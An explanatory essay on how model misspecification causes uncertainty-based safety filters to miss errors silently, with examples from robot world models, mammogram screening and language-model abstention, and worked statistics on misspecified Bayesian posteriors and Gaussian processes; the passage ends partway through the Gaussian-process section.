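# How model misspecification silently breaks uncertainty-based safety filters

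## How an uncertainty-triggered safety filter works and what it assumes

A safety filter is a rule that either allows an automated system's proposed action or answer or replaces it with a safe alternative. Engineers put such filters on robots, medical software and chatbots because these systems do well on most inputs but fail badly on a few that nobody can list in advance. Many filters therefore rely on an estimate of how uncertain the system's prediction is. The system acts alone unless the estimate is high, in which case it either hands the decision to a human or a backup controller (deferral) or gives no answer (abstention).

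The uncertainty estimate comes from a model that may be misspecified. A model is misspecified when it can't represent the true process behind the data, or when that process violates the model's assumptions. Such a model can make a bad prediction with a low uncertainty estimate, in which case the filter doesn't trigger.

### The rule and its threshold

Write x for the input (a camera image, a scan, a question), u(x) for the uncertainty score and τ for the threshold. The rule is:

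act if u(x) ≤ τ; otherwise defer or abstain.

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) follows Hsu and colleagues in splitting a robot's filter into a monitor that computes the risk, a fallback policy that supplies safe actions, and a mechanism that determines when the fallback takes over. Work on classifiers uses the same rule with the sign reversed, accepting a prediction when a confidence score reaches the threshold and rejecting it otherwise (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, 2024).

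A designer can set the threshold by comparing the expected loss from acting with the loss from deferring. Suppose a wrong action causes a loss C, a deferral causes a loss D, and the action is wrong with probability p. The expected loss from acting is pC, so acting is better whenever p is below D/C. If a mistake is twenty times as bad as a call to a human, the threshold is 5%. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces the optimality of this kind of rule to work by Chow in 1970. The rule is optimal for the real probability of error, but the system has only u(x). If u(x) is 3% on an input where the real probability is 40%, the system acts when it should defer, and nothing in the rule can detect the mistake.

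### A robot, a mammogram reader and a language model

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a filter for robots that work from camera images. It uses a world model, a neural network trained on recordings to predict what follows from an action. World models make wrong predictions about situations missing from the recordings. In one simulation, the recordings included no car driving into a certain obstacle, and the model predicted that the car would jump from the obstacle to a safe spot. Seo and colleagues therefore trained an ensemble of networks on the same data, each with different starting weights, and used the spread of their predictions as u(x). When the spread exceeds the threshold, the filter treats the predicted state as a failure, and the backup controller steers away from it.

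The score that Seo and colleagues use is not a probability, so they can't derive the threshold from how harmful each kind of error is. A threshold that is too strict interrupts ordinary motion, and one that is too loose lets unfamiliar situations through. They set it by conformal prediction, which calculates a threshold from the scores of held-out cases. They had no labelled examples of unfamiliar situations, so all the held-out cases were familiar. The calibration therefore limits how often the filter interrupts familiar motion, but not how often it misses unfamiliar motion, which is the more dangerous error.

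The medical filter comes from Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center, who applied it retrospectively to Dutch breast screening. The figures here are from *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. For each mammogram, the software computes a probability of malignancy and a separate uncertainty score. If the uncertainty is low, the software alone decides whether to recall the woman for further tests; otherwise, two radiologists read the images. The team used 41,469 exams, setting the thresholds on half of the patients and testing on the other half. The software read 38% of the exams alone, and the hybrid scheme found 6.6 cancers per thousand exams, compared with 6.7 for standard double reading.

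*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter for language models on short factual questions. Qwen3-14B writes a candidate answer. The system then prompts the same model to judge whether the answer is correct, and the relative weight the model puts on "True" and "False" gives a raw score. A logistic regression, fitted on 500 questions with known answers, turns the score into a probability that the answer is correct. The system shows the answer only if this probability exceeds a requested level and otherwise returns "IDK".

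At a requested level of 0.65, fewer than 35% of the answers shown should be wrong. On TriviaQA, the trivia dataset that also supplied the 500 fitting questions, 23.0% were wrong. Terven and colleagues then moved the filter unchanged to a second dataset, NQ-Open, and there 63.2% were wrong. (Their automatic grader rejected some valid answers, so the real error rates are lower, by an amount their partial review did not settle.)

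### What the uncertainty score measures

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself, so even a perfect model of a fair coin cannot predict the next toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true process, and more data or a better model can reduce it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) criticizes researchers for using the two terms inconsistently. A filter's designer still needs the distinction, because a self-driving car on an unfamiliar road surface faces epistemic uncertainty, and a score that tracks only known randomness will not rise there.

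Many models express their uncertainty as an interval, for instance "between 83 and 85 degrees, with 95% probability". The statement has two readings. On the Bayesian reading, the probability describes what to believe about this one case, given the data and the model's assumptions. It comes from the posterior, the probability distribution over the model's parameters after seeing the data. On the frequentist reading, the 95% describes a procedure. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, put it as a promise that 95 out of 100 similar predictions fall within their range. Coverage is the frequency with which the intervals really do contain the truth. (Papers on classifiers use the same word for the share of cases on which the system acts; below, that quantity is simply the share acted on.)

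If the model is right, the two readings agree on average. When the truth is drawn from the model's prior and the data are generated from that truth, 95% Bayesian intervals contain the truth 95% of the time. If the model is wrong, the Bayesian interval still follows correctly from its assumptions, but its coverage can be anything. For example, if an analyst averages repeated measurements and assumes a standard deviation of 1 when the real one is 2, the 95% interval is half as wide as it should be and contains the truth about 67% of the time.

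Calibration also describes only average behaviour. A score is calibrated if, among cases with a stated error probability of 5%, about 5% are errors, but the fifty errors in a thousand such cases could all fall on unusual patients. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes the related criticism that calibration after training gives a decision-maker no information about how far a particular prediction may be from the truth.

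For an ensemble there is an exact formula that separates the two kinds of uncertainty, or at least tries to. Let each of M members predict an outcome with mean μₘ and variance σₘ², and let μ̄ be the average of the means. Then:

total variance = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The total variance equals the mean of the members' variances plus the variance of the members' means. If we pick a member at random and draw an outcome from its prediction, the average squared outcome is the mean of σₘ² + μₘ². Subtracting μ̄² gives the total variance, because the mean of μₘ² minus μ̄² is the variance of the means. Researchers treat the mean of the variances as aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the means, which is ensemble disagreement, as epistemic uncertainty.

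Suppose three networks predict a car's stopping distance as 19, 20 and 21 metres, each with a variance of 4. The mean variance is 4 and the variance of the means is 0.67, so the total variance is 4.67. Now suppose the road is icy and the car needs 35 metres to stop. If the networks' inputs contain no information about the ice, all three variances stay the same, because the formula doesn't include the true distance.

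In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) divide the expected error of a prediction into noise, variation between trained models, and bias, which is the systematic gap between the average prediction and the truth. The usual epistemic estimate leaves out the bias. When a network learns its own noise level from data, the bias also inflates the noise estimate and so looks like randomness. A filter that thresholds only the disagreement between ensemble members will therefore miss the bias. A filter that thresholds the total variance has a somewhat better chance of catching it, but only if the bias was already visible in the training data.

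### Four ways a model can be wrong

*Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as strictly misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. The paper includes causal structure in that process, so a model that fits every observation through the wrong mechanism is still misspecified, and no test on the observations will reveal it.

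The simplest form of misspecification is a wrong function family. If an analyst fits a straight line to a curved relation, no slope or intercept can make it right. Strictly speaking, a model with the correct curve is also misspecified if its assumptions about noise are wrong. For example, it may assume bell-shaped errors with constant spread when the real errors include rare large jumps, or assume independent errors when they come in runs.

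Wrong hyperparameters are a borderline case of misspecification. A hyperparameter is a setting that the analyst chooses or tunes before the main fit. For example, a Gaussian process, which predicts a value at a new input from the values at related inputs, has a length scale, the distance over which values stay related. If the length scale is too long, the model treats distant observations as good evidence, and the computed uncertainty is too small. If the analyst fixed the length scale in advance, it is one of the model's assumptions and can be false; Cruz-Martinez and colleagues list misspecified priors among their examples. If the analyst tuned it on data and the right value was available, the mistake is a bad estimate within an adequate model. In both cases, the filter relies on an uncertainty that is too small. Jiménez and colleagues describe a similar problem with regularization, the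 penalty that keeps a network from fitting noise. It can bias predictions even when the network could represent the truth.

The remaining case is distribution shift, where the relation between inputs and outcomes changes at deployment. The model can then become wrong even if it was entirely right about its training data. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) gives a clean example, in which a simulated car enters a slippery zone where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in any of the training runs.

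In a milder kind of shift, the model meets out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those in the training data, but the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. A correctly specified model can cope with such inputs because its uncertainty grows where training data are sparse. A model from the wrong family may look fine until one arrives, so misspecification and distribution shift tend to occur together in practice. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues regard the two terms as overlapping names, from different professions, for the same underlying problem. The distinction is still useful because an analyst can use the training data to look for a wrong model family, but not to detect a later change in the relation.

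### Silent failure and visible failure

A silent failure is a harmful error made while the score is at or below the threshold. Its probability is a joint one:

P(harm and u(x) ≤ τ) = P(harm, given u(x) ≤ τ) × P(u(x) ≤ τ)

Traub and colleagues distinguish the joint probability from the conditional probability on the right, which they call selective risk. The two can differ greatly. At a requested level of 0.85, the simple filter of Terven and colleagues showed an answer to only one of the 500 NQ-Open questions, and that answer was wrong, so the selective risk was 100% while the rate of silent failure was 0.2%. A patient whose scan the software has just read alone should care about the selective risk, while a hospital deciding whether to install the software needs the joint probability.

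An uncertainty-triggered filter is expected to miss some errors. If u(x) is a calibrated probability of harm and the filter acts only when u(x) is at most τ, the errors it misses make up at most τ times the share of inputs it acts on. Whoever chose τ accepted errors up to that limit, and a wrong model shows up as an excess over it. At the requested level of 0.65 (τ = 0.35), Terven and colleagues' filter answered 40.2% of the TriviaQA questions, so the limit was wrong answers on 14.1% of all questions, and the observed rate was 9.2%. On NQ-Open, it answered 21.2% of the questions and gave wrong answers on 13.4% of all questions, above the limit of 7.4%.

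In the mammogram study, two of the cancers that the software would have missed had uncertainty scores of 0.86 and 0.98, so the filter would have sent those scans to radiologists. But a 52-year-old woman's scan scored 0.57, which counted as certain, so under the hybrid scheme no radiologist would have read it. In the original screening, radiologists had recalled her and found an early cancer.

A filter can also fail by stopping too often. On December 20, 2025, a blackout darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its robotaxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote human to confirm. It does not explain what triggers a request. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported over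 1,500 stalled robotaxis and an ambulance delayed by 40 minutes. Deferral is safe only if the fallback is available and stopping does no harm, and a blackout breaks both assumptions for a whole fleet at once.

Still, everyone could see the stalled cars, and within days Waymo announced changes, including updates to let the cars proceed "more decisively" in an outage. A silent failure creates no pressure to fix it until someone discovers the harm. I remain worried because frequent stopping is not a sign of caution in the right places.

 

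Moon gave open language models a scoring rule with a stated threshold of 0.75. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

The same filter can flag too few states in one system and too many in another. When Cao and Bansal ran UNISafe on their slippery car, the ensemble's disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car hit the obstacle. On a simulated robot arm, the same method flagged so many states as unfamiliar that the arm stalled. Lowering the threshold would flag even more of the arm's states, and it might not prevent the car's collision, since the disagreement was no higher inside the slippery zone than outside it.

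### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorem can prove that a failure must occur, or cannot occur, in every system that meets its assumptions, but it doesn't establish how many deployed systems meet them. In a simulation, the experimenter sets the ground truth and can compare it directly with the computed uncertainty, but the result may depend on choosing a ground truth that demonstrates the point. Researchers can use benchmarks to compare many methods on real data, but only under the distribution shifts that someone thought to collect.

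Robot experiments include physical consequences but tend to be small. Cao and Bansal used 20 recorded runs per condition in their hardware tests. Even if a filter had no failures in 20 independent runs, its true failure rate could be nearly 14%, the upper bound at 95% confidence. Language-model experiments can cover thousands of questions, but counting wrong trivia answers is a poor substitute for measuring actual harm, and grading the answers introduces more errors.

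Accident investigations deal with real harm, but they usually start from a case that went wrong, so they don't provide a failure rate. The company also often holds the relevant records. SFCTA noted that at the San Francisco hearing on the blackout, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators the company had for its fleet.

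## Theorems on Bayesian posteriors when the model family is wrong

Many filters measure epistemic uncertainty by the spread of a posterior, which shrinks as data accumulate. When the model family contains the true process, a filter that thresholds this spread works as intended: the system defers while it has little data and acts alone once it has learned enough. When the family doesn't contain the true process, the posterior usually shrinks anyway, but around a wrong parameter. Statisticians have worked out where it concentrates and how wide it is as it shrinks, so in simple models one can calculate the filter's failure in advance.

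### Where the posterior ends up

Suppose the observations x₁, …, xₙ are independent draws from a true density p₀, and the model offers a density p_θ for each parameter value θ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability that θ gives to the data. For any two values θ and θ′, therefore,

log posterior odds of θ over θ′ = log prior odds + Σ log [p_θ(xᵢ) / p_θ′(xᵢ)]

The prior enters once, while the sum gains a term with every observation. The average size of a term depends on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far p_θ is from the truth:

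KL(p₀‖p_θ) = E₀ log [p₀(x) / p_θ(x)]

E₀ denotes the average over the true distribution. The divergence is zero if p_θ is the truth and positive otherwise. Since log p₀ cancels, the average term in the sum equals KL(p₀‖p_θ′) − KL(p₀‖p_θ). If the divergence for θ is only 0.01 larger than for θ′, the odds of θ against θ′ typically shrink by a factor of about e¹⁰, or 22,000, after 1,000 observations, and by about e¹⁰⁰ after 10,000.

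This calculation does not require θ′ to be correct. The value with the smallest divergence is the pseudo-true parameter, θ*, and the posterior odds favoring it over any other value grow exponentially even if all the values describe the data badly.

Comparing parameter values two at a time doesn't prove convergence, because a model has infinitely many values and some bad ones may fit the data by luck. According to *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012), Berk proved in 1966 and 1970 that the posterior converges to θ*. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters. The extension mainly requires that the prior give enough weight to the neighbourhood of θ* and that the model not be too complex for the amount of data. The first condition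 alone isn't enough. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the prior supports the neighbourhood of θ* but concentration still needs further assumptions.

Engineers rarely compute the exact posterior for large models. Many use variational Bayes, which replaces it with the nearest member of a simpler family of distributions. Wang and Blei proved in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* that this approximation, like the exact posterior, centres on the parameter value that minimises the KL divergence to the true data distribution.

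The pseudo-true parameter can be good enough for some purposes. If an analyst models a flexible curve with bell-shaped noise and the real noise has another shape, the posterior still converges to the right curve under the conditions of the 2006 theorem. *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters* (Hoff and Wakefield, 2018) shows that for exponential families, a broad class of models, θ* reproduces certain true averages however wrong the rest of the model is. In such cases the posterior is centred in the right place, but its width may still be wrong.

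### How wide the posterior is

With one parameter, the width depends on two numbers, both calculated at θ*:

V = −E₀ [second derivative of log p_θ(x) with respect to θ]

D = E₀ [(first derivative of log p_θ(x) with respect to θ)²]

V is the average curvature of the log-probability, and D is the variance of its slope from one observation to the next.

With plenty of data, the log-probability of the whole dataset is close to a parabola with curvature nV around its peak θ̂, the maximum likelihood estimate. The logarithm of a normal density is also a parabola, so the posterior is close to a normal distribution with centre θ̂ and variance V⁻¹/n.

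The actual variance of θ̂ across datasets follows from the slopes of the n observations, which add up to zero at θ̂. At θ* their sum is random, with mean zero and variance nD, and moving θ by one unit changes the sum by about nV. So θ̂ − θ* is roughly the sum at θ* divided by nV, and its variance is about nD/(nV)², which is V⁻¹DV⁻¹/n. With several parameters, the formula is the same but V and D are matrices. Statisticians call it the sandwich covariance because D sits between two copies of V⁻¹.

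If the model is right, D equals V, so the sandwich reduces to V⁻¹ and the posterior has the correct width. D and V generally differ when the model is wrong, but the posterior's limiting width doesn't depend on D. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, points out that when the true model is unknown, the sandwich is the smallest variance an unbiased estimator of θ* can have. A posterior narrower than the sandwich therefore implies more precision than any such estimator can achieve.

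In the earlier example of averaged measurements, the assumed noise variance was 1 and the true variance was 4, so V = 1 and D = 4. The posterior variance is 1/n, but the estimate's actual variance is 4/n. Both shrink at the same rate, so the 95% interval's coverage stays at about 67% regardless of the number of observations.

If the real variance is instead 1/4, the interval is twice as wide as it should be and contains the mean more than 99.9% of the time. Kleijn and van der Vaart note that in this example the coverage of a nominal 95% interval can come arbitrarily close to 0 or to 1, depending on the real variance. A filter that uses such an interval could defer far too rarely or far too often, and the analyst can't tell which from the interval.

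Koers, Szabó and van der Vaart (2023), in *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models*, extended the theory to a shortcut common in physics. When the exact probability of the data is too hard to compute, researchers replace it with a normal distribution that has the correct mean and covariance. Under the paper's conditions, the posterior still finds the true parameter, but its variance can be larger than, equal to or smaller than the sandwich variance. A disagreement in cosmology motivated the work. Different methods gave estimates of the universe's expansion rate with error bars that don't overlap, and the theory is needed to judge whether the models or statistical error caused this.

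### A straight line fitted to a curve

If the posterior's centre is right, a wrong width is a limited problem for a filter, because the error and the stated uncertainty shrink together. A wrong centre is much worse, as a small example shows.

Suppose the true relationship is y = x² plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.1, and the training inputs are uniform on [−1, 1]. The analyst fits a straight line, y = a + bx, with a vague prior and estimates the noise level s from the data.

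The pseudo-true line is flat at 1/3, the average of x², because the curve is symmetric around zero and no slope improves the fit. The noise estimate includes both the real noise and the line's misfit. The misfit, x² − 1/3, has variance 1/5 − 1/9 = 0.089, and the real noise adds 0.01, so the estimated noise standard deviation settles near √0.099, or 0.31, about three times the real value. Neural networks that learn their noise level also count misfit as noise.

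The epistemic variance of the line's height at input x is

(s²/n)(1 + 3x²)

The 1 comes from uncertainty about the height of the line and the 3x² from uncertainty about its slope. At x = 2, outside the training range, the variance is 13s²/n.

At x = 2, the true value is 4 and the prediction is close to 1/3, so the error is about 3.67 at any sample size. The epistemic standard deviation is about 0.11 with 100 training points and 0.011 with 10,000. If a filter defers when this standard deviation exceeds 0.1, the system correctly defers with 100 points but acts on the wrong prediction with about 130 or more. Collecting more data, the usual advice for reducing epistemic uncertainty, therefore causes the system to make an error without warning where it previously deferred safely.

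With 10,000 points, thresholding the total uncertainty instead, which includes the inflated noise estimate, would not separate x = 0 from x = 2 in practice. The total standard deviation is 0.3145 at x = 0 and 0.3147 at x = 2, so any practical threshold would stop the system at both inputs or at neither.

A simple check on fresh data from the training range would not reveal the problem either. The 95% prediction interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.95 and contains about 96% of new outcomes there. The misses cluster at the edges, and at x = 1 the interval contains only about 31% of outcomes. An analyst would have to check coverage by input to notice this.

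The example is artificial, and a plot of the data would show the curve at once, but nobody can make that plot with forty inputs instead of one. In *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, White, Bandy and Portone (2025) similarly fitted a line to noisy data from a sine curve. As they raised the number of points from 15 to 50 to 250, the posterior narrowed around a line that didn't follow the curve.

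### When the posterior misses even the best parameter

In the results so far, the posterior still concentrates around the best parameter in the model family. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, built a simple regression problem in which it doesn't, at least not at ordinary sample sizes.

In the simplest version, a fair coin decides how each data point is generated. On heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1, and y is noise with mean zero and variance σ₀². On tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). The true curve is y = 0, and about half of the data lie exactly on it. The model consists of polynomials of every degree up to 50, each with the same noise variance at all inputs. The model is wrong only in this constant variance, because the real noise variance is zero for half the points and σ₀² for the rest. The pseudo-true parameter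 is the flat line y = 0 with noise variance σ₀²/2, and the prior gives the flat-line model substantial weight.

As data accumulated, the posterior nevertheless moved towards polynomials of higher and higher degree, which wiggled away from zero and predicted badly. With 100 points the overfitting was plain. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at (0, 0), the same procedure worked very well, so those points had caused the overfitting even though they lay exactly on the correct curve.

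This happens because a Bayesian predicts by averaging over the posterior. The high-degree polynomials in the posterior nearly agree at x = 0 and disagree elsewhere, so their average prediction is narrow at zero and wide away from it. This pattern resembles the real noise, and no single polynomial with constant noise can produce it. Half of all outcomes fall at x = 0, where a narrow prediction gets a very good logarithmic score (the log of the probability given to what happened). The average prediction therefore scores better than the best single member of the model, even though its central curve is wrong.

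Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because in information theory a better log score corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data. If the model and prior were right, the mixture would beat a parameter drawn from the prior by K units of log score with probability at most e⁻ᴷ. In a related experiment with 50 random input variables, four of which mattered, the mixture's lead over the best parameter after about 90 data points corresponded to a probability below e⁻³⁰. But an analyst with real data doesn't know the best parameter, so they can't calculate this lead directly.

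In the same experiment, Grünwald and van Ommen compared the squared error that the posterior predicted with the squared error it actually made. The posterior was overconfident, which is a problem for filters that rely on its uncertainty. It eventually recovered, but it needed far more data than a correct model would, and more still when they allowed 100 variables instead of 50. Ridge regression, which uses one large model with a penalty on its coefficients, failed in the same way, so averaging over many models was not the cause.

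This doesn't contradict the concentration theorems, whose conditions are stronger than those needed for a correct model. The problem arises only if an average of models in the family can be closer to the truth than any single model in it. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the setup to be "evil", and they did not prove that the posterior would fail forever with unlimited model size. But the effect persisted, on a smaller scale, when they moved the easy points and added a little noise to them. Ordinary datasets often contain many easy, nearly noiseless cases, so the example is less unusual than it looks.

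Their remedy is to learn more slowly. They raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

At η = 1 this is ordinary Bayes, and at η = 0 the data have no influence. Choosing η is difficult. The standard Bayesian method picks the value whose averaged predictions score best, but hypercompression improves that score, so the method tends to choose values close to 1.

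Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes algorithm goes through the data in order. For each candidate η, it computes the posterior from the points seen so far, then the expected log loss of predicting the next point with a single parameter drawn from that posterior. It chooses the η with the smallest total loss. Predictions from a single parameter can't benefit from averaging over parameters as the mixture's do, so this criterion favours a posterior concentrated near θ*. In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose η ≈ 0.4 and predicted well. When the model was correct, it did only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes. It takes more computation than ordinary Bayes because it needs a new posterior for every candidate and every data point.

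### Repairs that widen the posterior

SafeBayes brings the posterior back to the pseudo-true parameter. Other repairs accept that destination and correct the width around it.

The direct approach is to estimate D from the data and use the sandwich covariance in place of V⁻¹. Hoff and Wakefield tested it on a regression in which the noise grew with the input while the model assumed constant noise. With 500 observations, the uncorrected 95% intervals for the slope covered the true value only 68% of the time, and the corrected ones covered it 93–94% of the time. With ten observations, plugging in an estimate of D gave coverage of 65–69%, because ten points are too few to estimate D well. Treating D as unknown and averaging over its possible values raised coverage to 87%, or to 95% with some accurate prior information about the coefficients.

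Bagging avoids the explicit calculation. The analyst draws many new datasets from the original one with replacement, computes a posterior for each, and averages the posteriors. Fan, Ohn and colleagues (2025), in *Variational bagging*, report a theorem by Huggins and Miller on the result. If each new dataset is as large as the original, the covariance of the average is

(V⁻¹ + V⁻¹DV⁻¹)/n

This covariance is the sum of the ordinary posterior covariance and the sandwich covariance, so it is conservative. In the example of the mean, it gives a variance of 5/n where 4/n would be right, and the 95% interval covers about 97%. If the model is correct, the variance is twice what it should be. An analyst can reduce the excess by changing the size of the new datasets. The method requires a separate posterior for each dataset, so Fan and colleagues replace each posterior with a fast variational approximation.

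All of these repairs address only uncertainty about the pseudo-true parameter, which severely limits their use in a filter, as the straight-line example shows. The table applies the large-sample formulas to the prediction at x = 2, where the error is 3.67 throughout. The learning rate of 0.4 comes from the polynomial experiment and is used here only for illustration.

| Posterior | Epistemic s.d., 100 points | Epistemic s.d., 10,000 points | Points at which a filter with threshold 0.1 starts to act |
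|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.11 | 0.011 | about 130 |
| Sandwich | 0.14 | 0.014 | about 190 |
| Bagging, full-size datasets | 0.18 | 0.018 | about 320 |
| Learning rate 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.018 | about 320 |

Each repair delays the silent failure by at most a few hundred data points, because the variances still shrink in proportion to 1/n while the error doesn't. Even a correct interval for θ* only covers the best-fitting parameter in the wrong model family, whereas the filter needs to account for the difference between that model and the true system.

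### Posteriors that keep some spread

A more recent proposal changes what the posterior is for. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, start from the fact that the ordinary posterior is the solution to an optimization problem. Among all distributions Q over the parameters, it minimizes

−(1/n) Σ E_Q [log p_θ(xᵢ)] + KL(Q‖prior)/n

The first term scores each parameter separately and then averages the scores. An average of scores can't beat the best score, so once the prior term has faded, the optimum is to put all the weight on θ*. The predictively oriented posterior swaps the order of the logarithm and the average:

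−(1/n) Σ log E_Q [p_θ(xᵢ)] + KL(Q‖prior)/n

The first term now scores the averaged prediction. The optimal posterior still concentrates on a single parameter value if that value explains all the data. But when different values explain different parts of the data, a mixture scores better, so the posterior stays spread out no matter how much data arrives.

McLatchie and colleagues illustrate this with a regression in which one coefficient is +2 or −2 at random for each observation. Ordinary least squares would estimate it as 0, which describes none of the observations, whereas a mixture of +2 and −2 reproduces the data exactly. They also used a regression to predict redshift, the stretching of light that astronomers use to gauge distance, on data from about 78,000 galaxies and quasars. The ordinary posterior's intervals were overconfident at nominal levels above 90%, and the new posterior's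 coverage was far better.

Mixing was also the problem in the polynomial experiment. Grünwald and van Ommen wanted the best single curve and treated the mixture's better log score as a symptom, whereas McLatchie and colleagues make that score the goal. Which view suits a filter depends on the harm. A better log score helps little if the system acts on the central prediction and that prediction is wrong.

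In the straight-line example, the prediction-oriented posterior would not collapse. A mixture of lines with different slopes gives the training data a higher average log score than the flat line does, so some disagreement about the slope would remain, and at x = 2 it would appear as epistemic uncertainty that more data can't remove. When White and colleagues fitted lines to increasingly curved data, the ordinary posterior stayed narrow while the prediction-oriented one widened. The prediction-oriented posterior also did better in a simulation of a pollutant moving through groundwater, where their model left out part of the physics.

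McLatchie and colleagues prove that the predictions become calibrated if some mixture of the model's members reproduces the truth. Otherwise a gap remains with any amount of data, although it may be small. If no mixture improves on the best single member, there is no predictive reason to keep any spread, even if the model is wrong. McLatchie and colleagues also describe simple implementations as infeasible for high-dimensional problems. White and colleagues found that estimating the new objective from 100 random parameter draws could give an error of about 600%, compared with at most about 20% for the ordinary one. They needed 10,000 draws for a reliable value, which is prohibitive when each draw requires a computationally intensive simulation.

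Extrapolation is the hardest limit for safety. The remaining spread reflects how badly single parameters fit the training data, and it need not track the size of the error elsewhere. The lines that remain in the mixture disagree at x = 2, but their disagreement need not be close to 3.67. White and colleagues do not settle how well such uncertainties extrapolate, and they warn that one of their shortcuts, which ignores correlations between data points, could make extrapolation worse.

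## Theorems and simulations on Gaussian processes with a wrong kernel

A straight line fitted to a curve stays wrong however much data is added. A Gaussian process is far more flexible because its kernel specifies only how strongly the function's values at different inputs are related, not the function's shape. With the usual kernels and enough data everywhere, it can approximate any continuous function. But a safety filter has to work for inputs with little data nearby, where the kernel largely determines both the prediction and its uncertainty.

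### A variance that ignores the observed values

Suppose an analyst has observations y at t inputs, with noise of variance λ. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of those inputs, and kₓ the list of kernel values between them and a new input x. If the prior mean is zero, the posterior mean and variance at x are

μ(x) = kₓᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ kₓ

where I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the observations. The variance is the prior variance k(x, x) minus the part that the data explain. The observations y appear only in the formula for the mean, so as long as the kernel's settings are fixed, the variance depends on where the analyst measured and not on the results. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, use this property in one of their algorithms, which picks a whole batch of inputs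 by their variance before it receives any of the results. For a filter that thresholds σ(x), the same property means that no observation, however surprising, can raise the score.

The most common kernel is the squared exponential, k = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two inputs and ℓ is the length scale. Its prior variance is 1. After a single noise-free observation of 0, the prediction for an input at distance 1 has mean 0 and variance 1 − k². If the true length scale is 1, the standard deviation is 0.80. An analyst who wrongly assumes ℓ = 4 computes a standard deviation of 0.25 and a 95% interval from −0.48 to 0.48. The true value lies in that interval about 46% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for smaller errors, always with an assumed length scale of 4.

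| True length scale | Actual s.d. | Reported s.d. | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 46% |

An observation of 0 is a favorable case because the predicted mean is still correct. If the observation were 2, the model with ℓ = 4 would predict 1.94, while the correct model would predict 1.21. The reported standard deviation would still be 0.25, and coverage would fall to about 32%.

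A filter that defers when the standard deviation exceeds 0.5 should act only within a distance of 0.54 from the observation. With the wrong length scale, it acts up to a distance of 2.1, where the actual standard deviation is 0.99 and the observation gives almost no information about the function.

The data can contain strong evidence of the mistake without affecting the filter. Suppose the analyst takes a second measurement at distance 1 and gets 1.5. That is six reported standard deviations from the prediction, but fewer than two actual ones. The reported uncertainty at every other input is still the same as if the measurement had been 0. Monitoring σ(x) would therefore never expose the wrong length scale, but comparing each new measurement with its prediction would expose it immediately.

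Assuming too short a length scale is safer than assuming one that is too long. If the true length scale is 4 and the analyst assumes 1, the interval extends more than six actual standard deviations to each side, and the filter merely defers too often.

### Fitting the kernel to the data

Analysts rarely keep the kernel's settings fixed. Their software picks the settings that make the observed data most probable, so the observed values affect the uncertainty, but only through those settings.

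In the example with two measurements, 0 and then v at distance 1, the most probable length scale is the one at which the model's standard deviation for the second measurement equals the size of v. If v is 0.8, the length scale is about 1. If v is 1.5, the length scale goes to zero and the model treats every unvisited input as unknown, which is the cautious response that the fixed kernel lacked. But if the true length scale is 1, there is a 24% chance that v is within 0.25 of zero, which gives a fitted length scale of 4 or more and makes the model overconfident.

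Software can also fit the scale of the kernel, a factor s² that multiplies every variance. For noise-free data the best value is s² = yᵀK⁻¹y/t. With the length scale wrongly fixed at 4 and measurements of 0 and 1.5, s is 4.3, so every standard deviation becomes 4.3 times as large. But if all the measurements are 0, s is 0 and so is every standard deviation.

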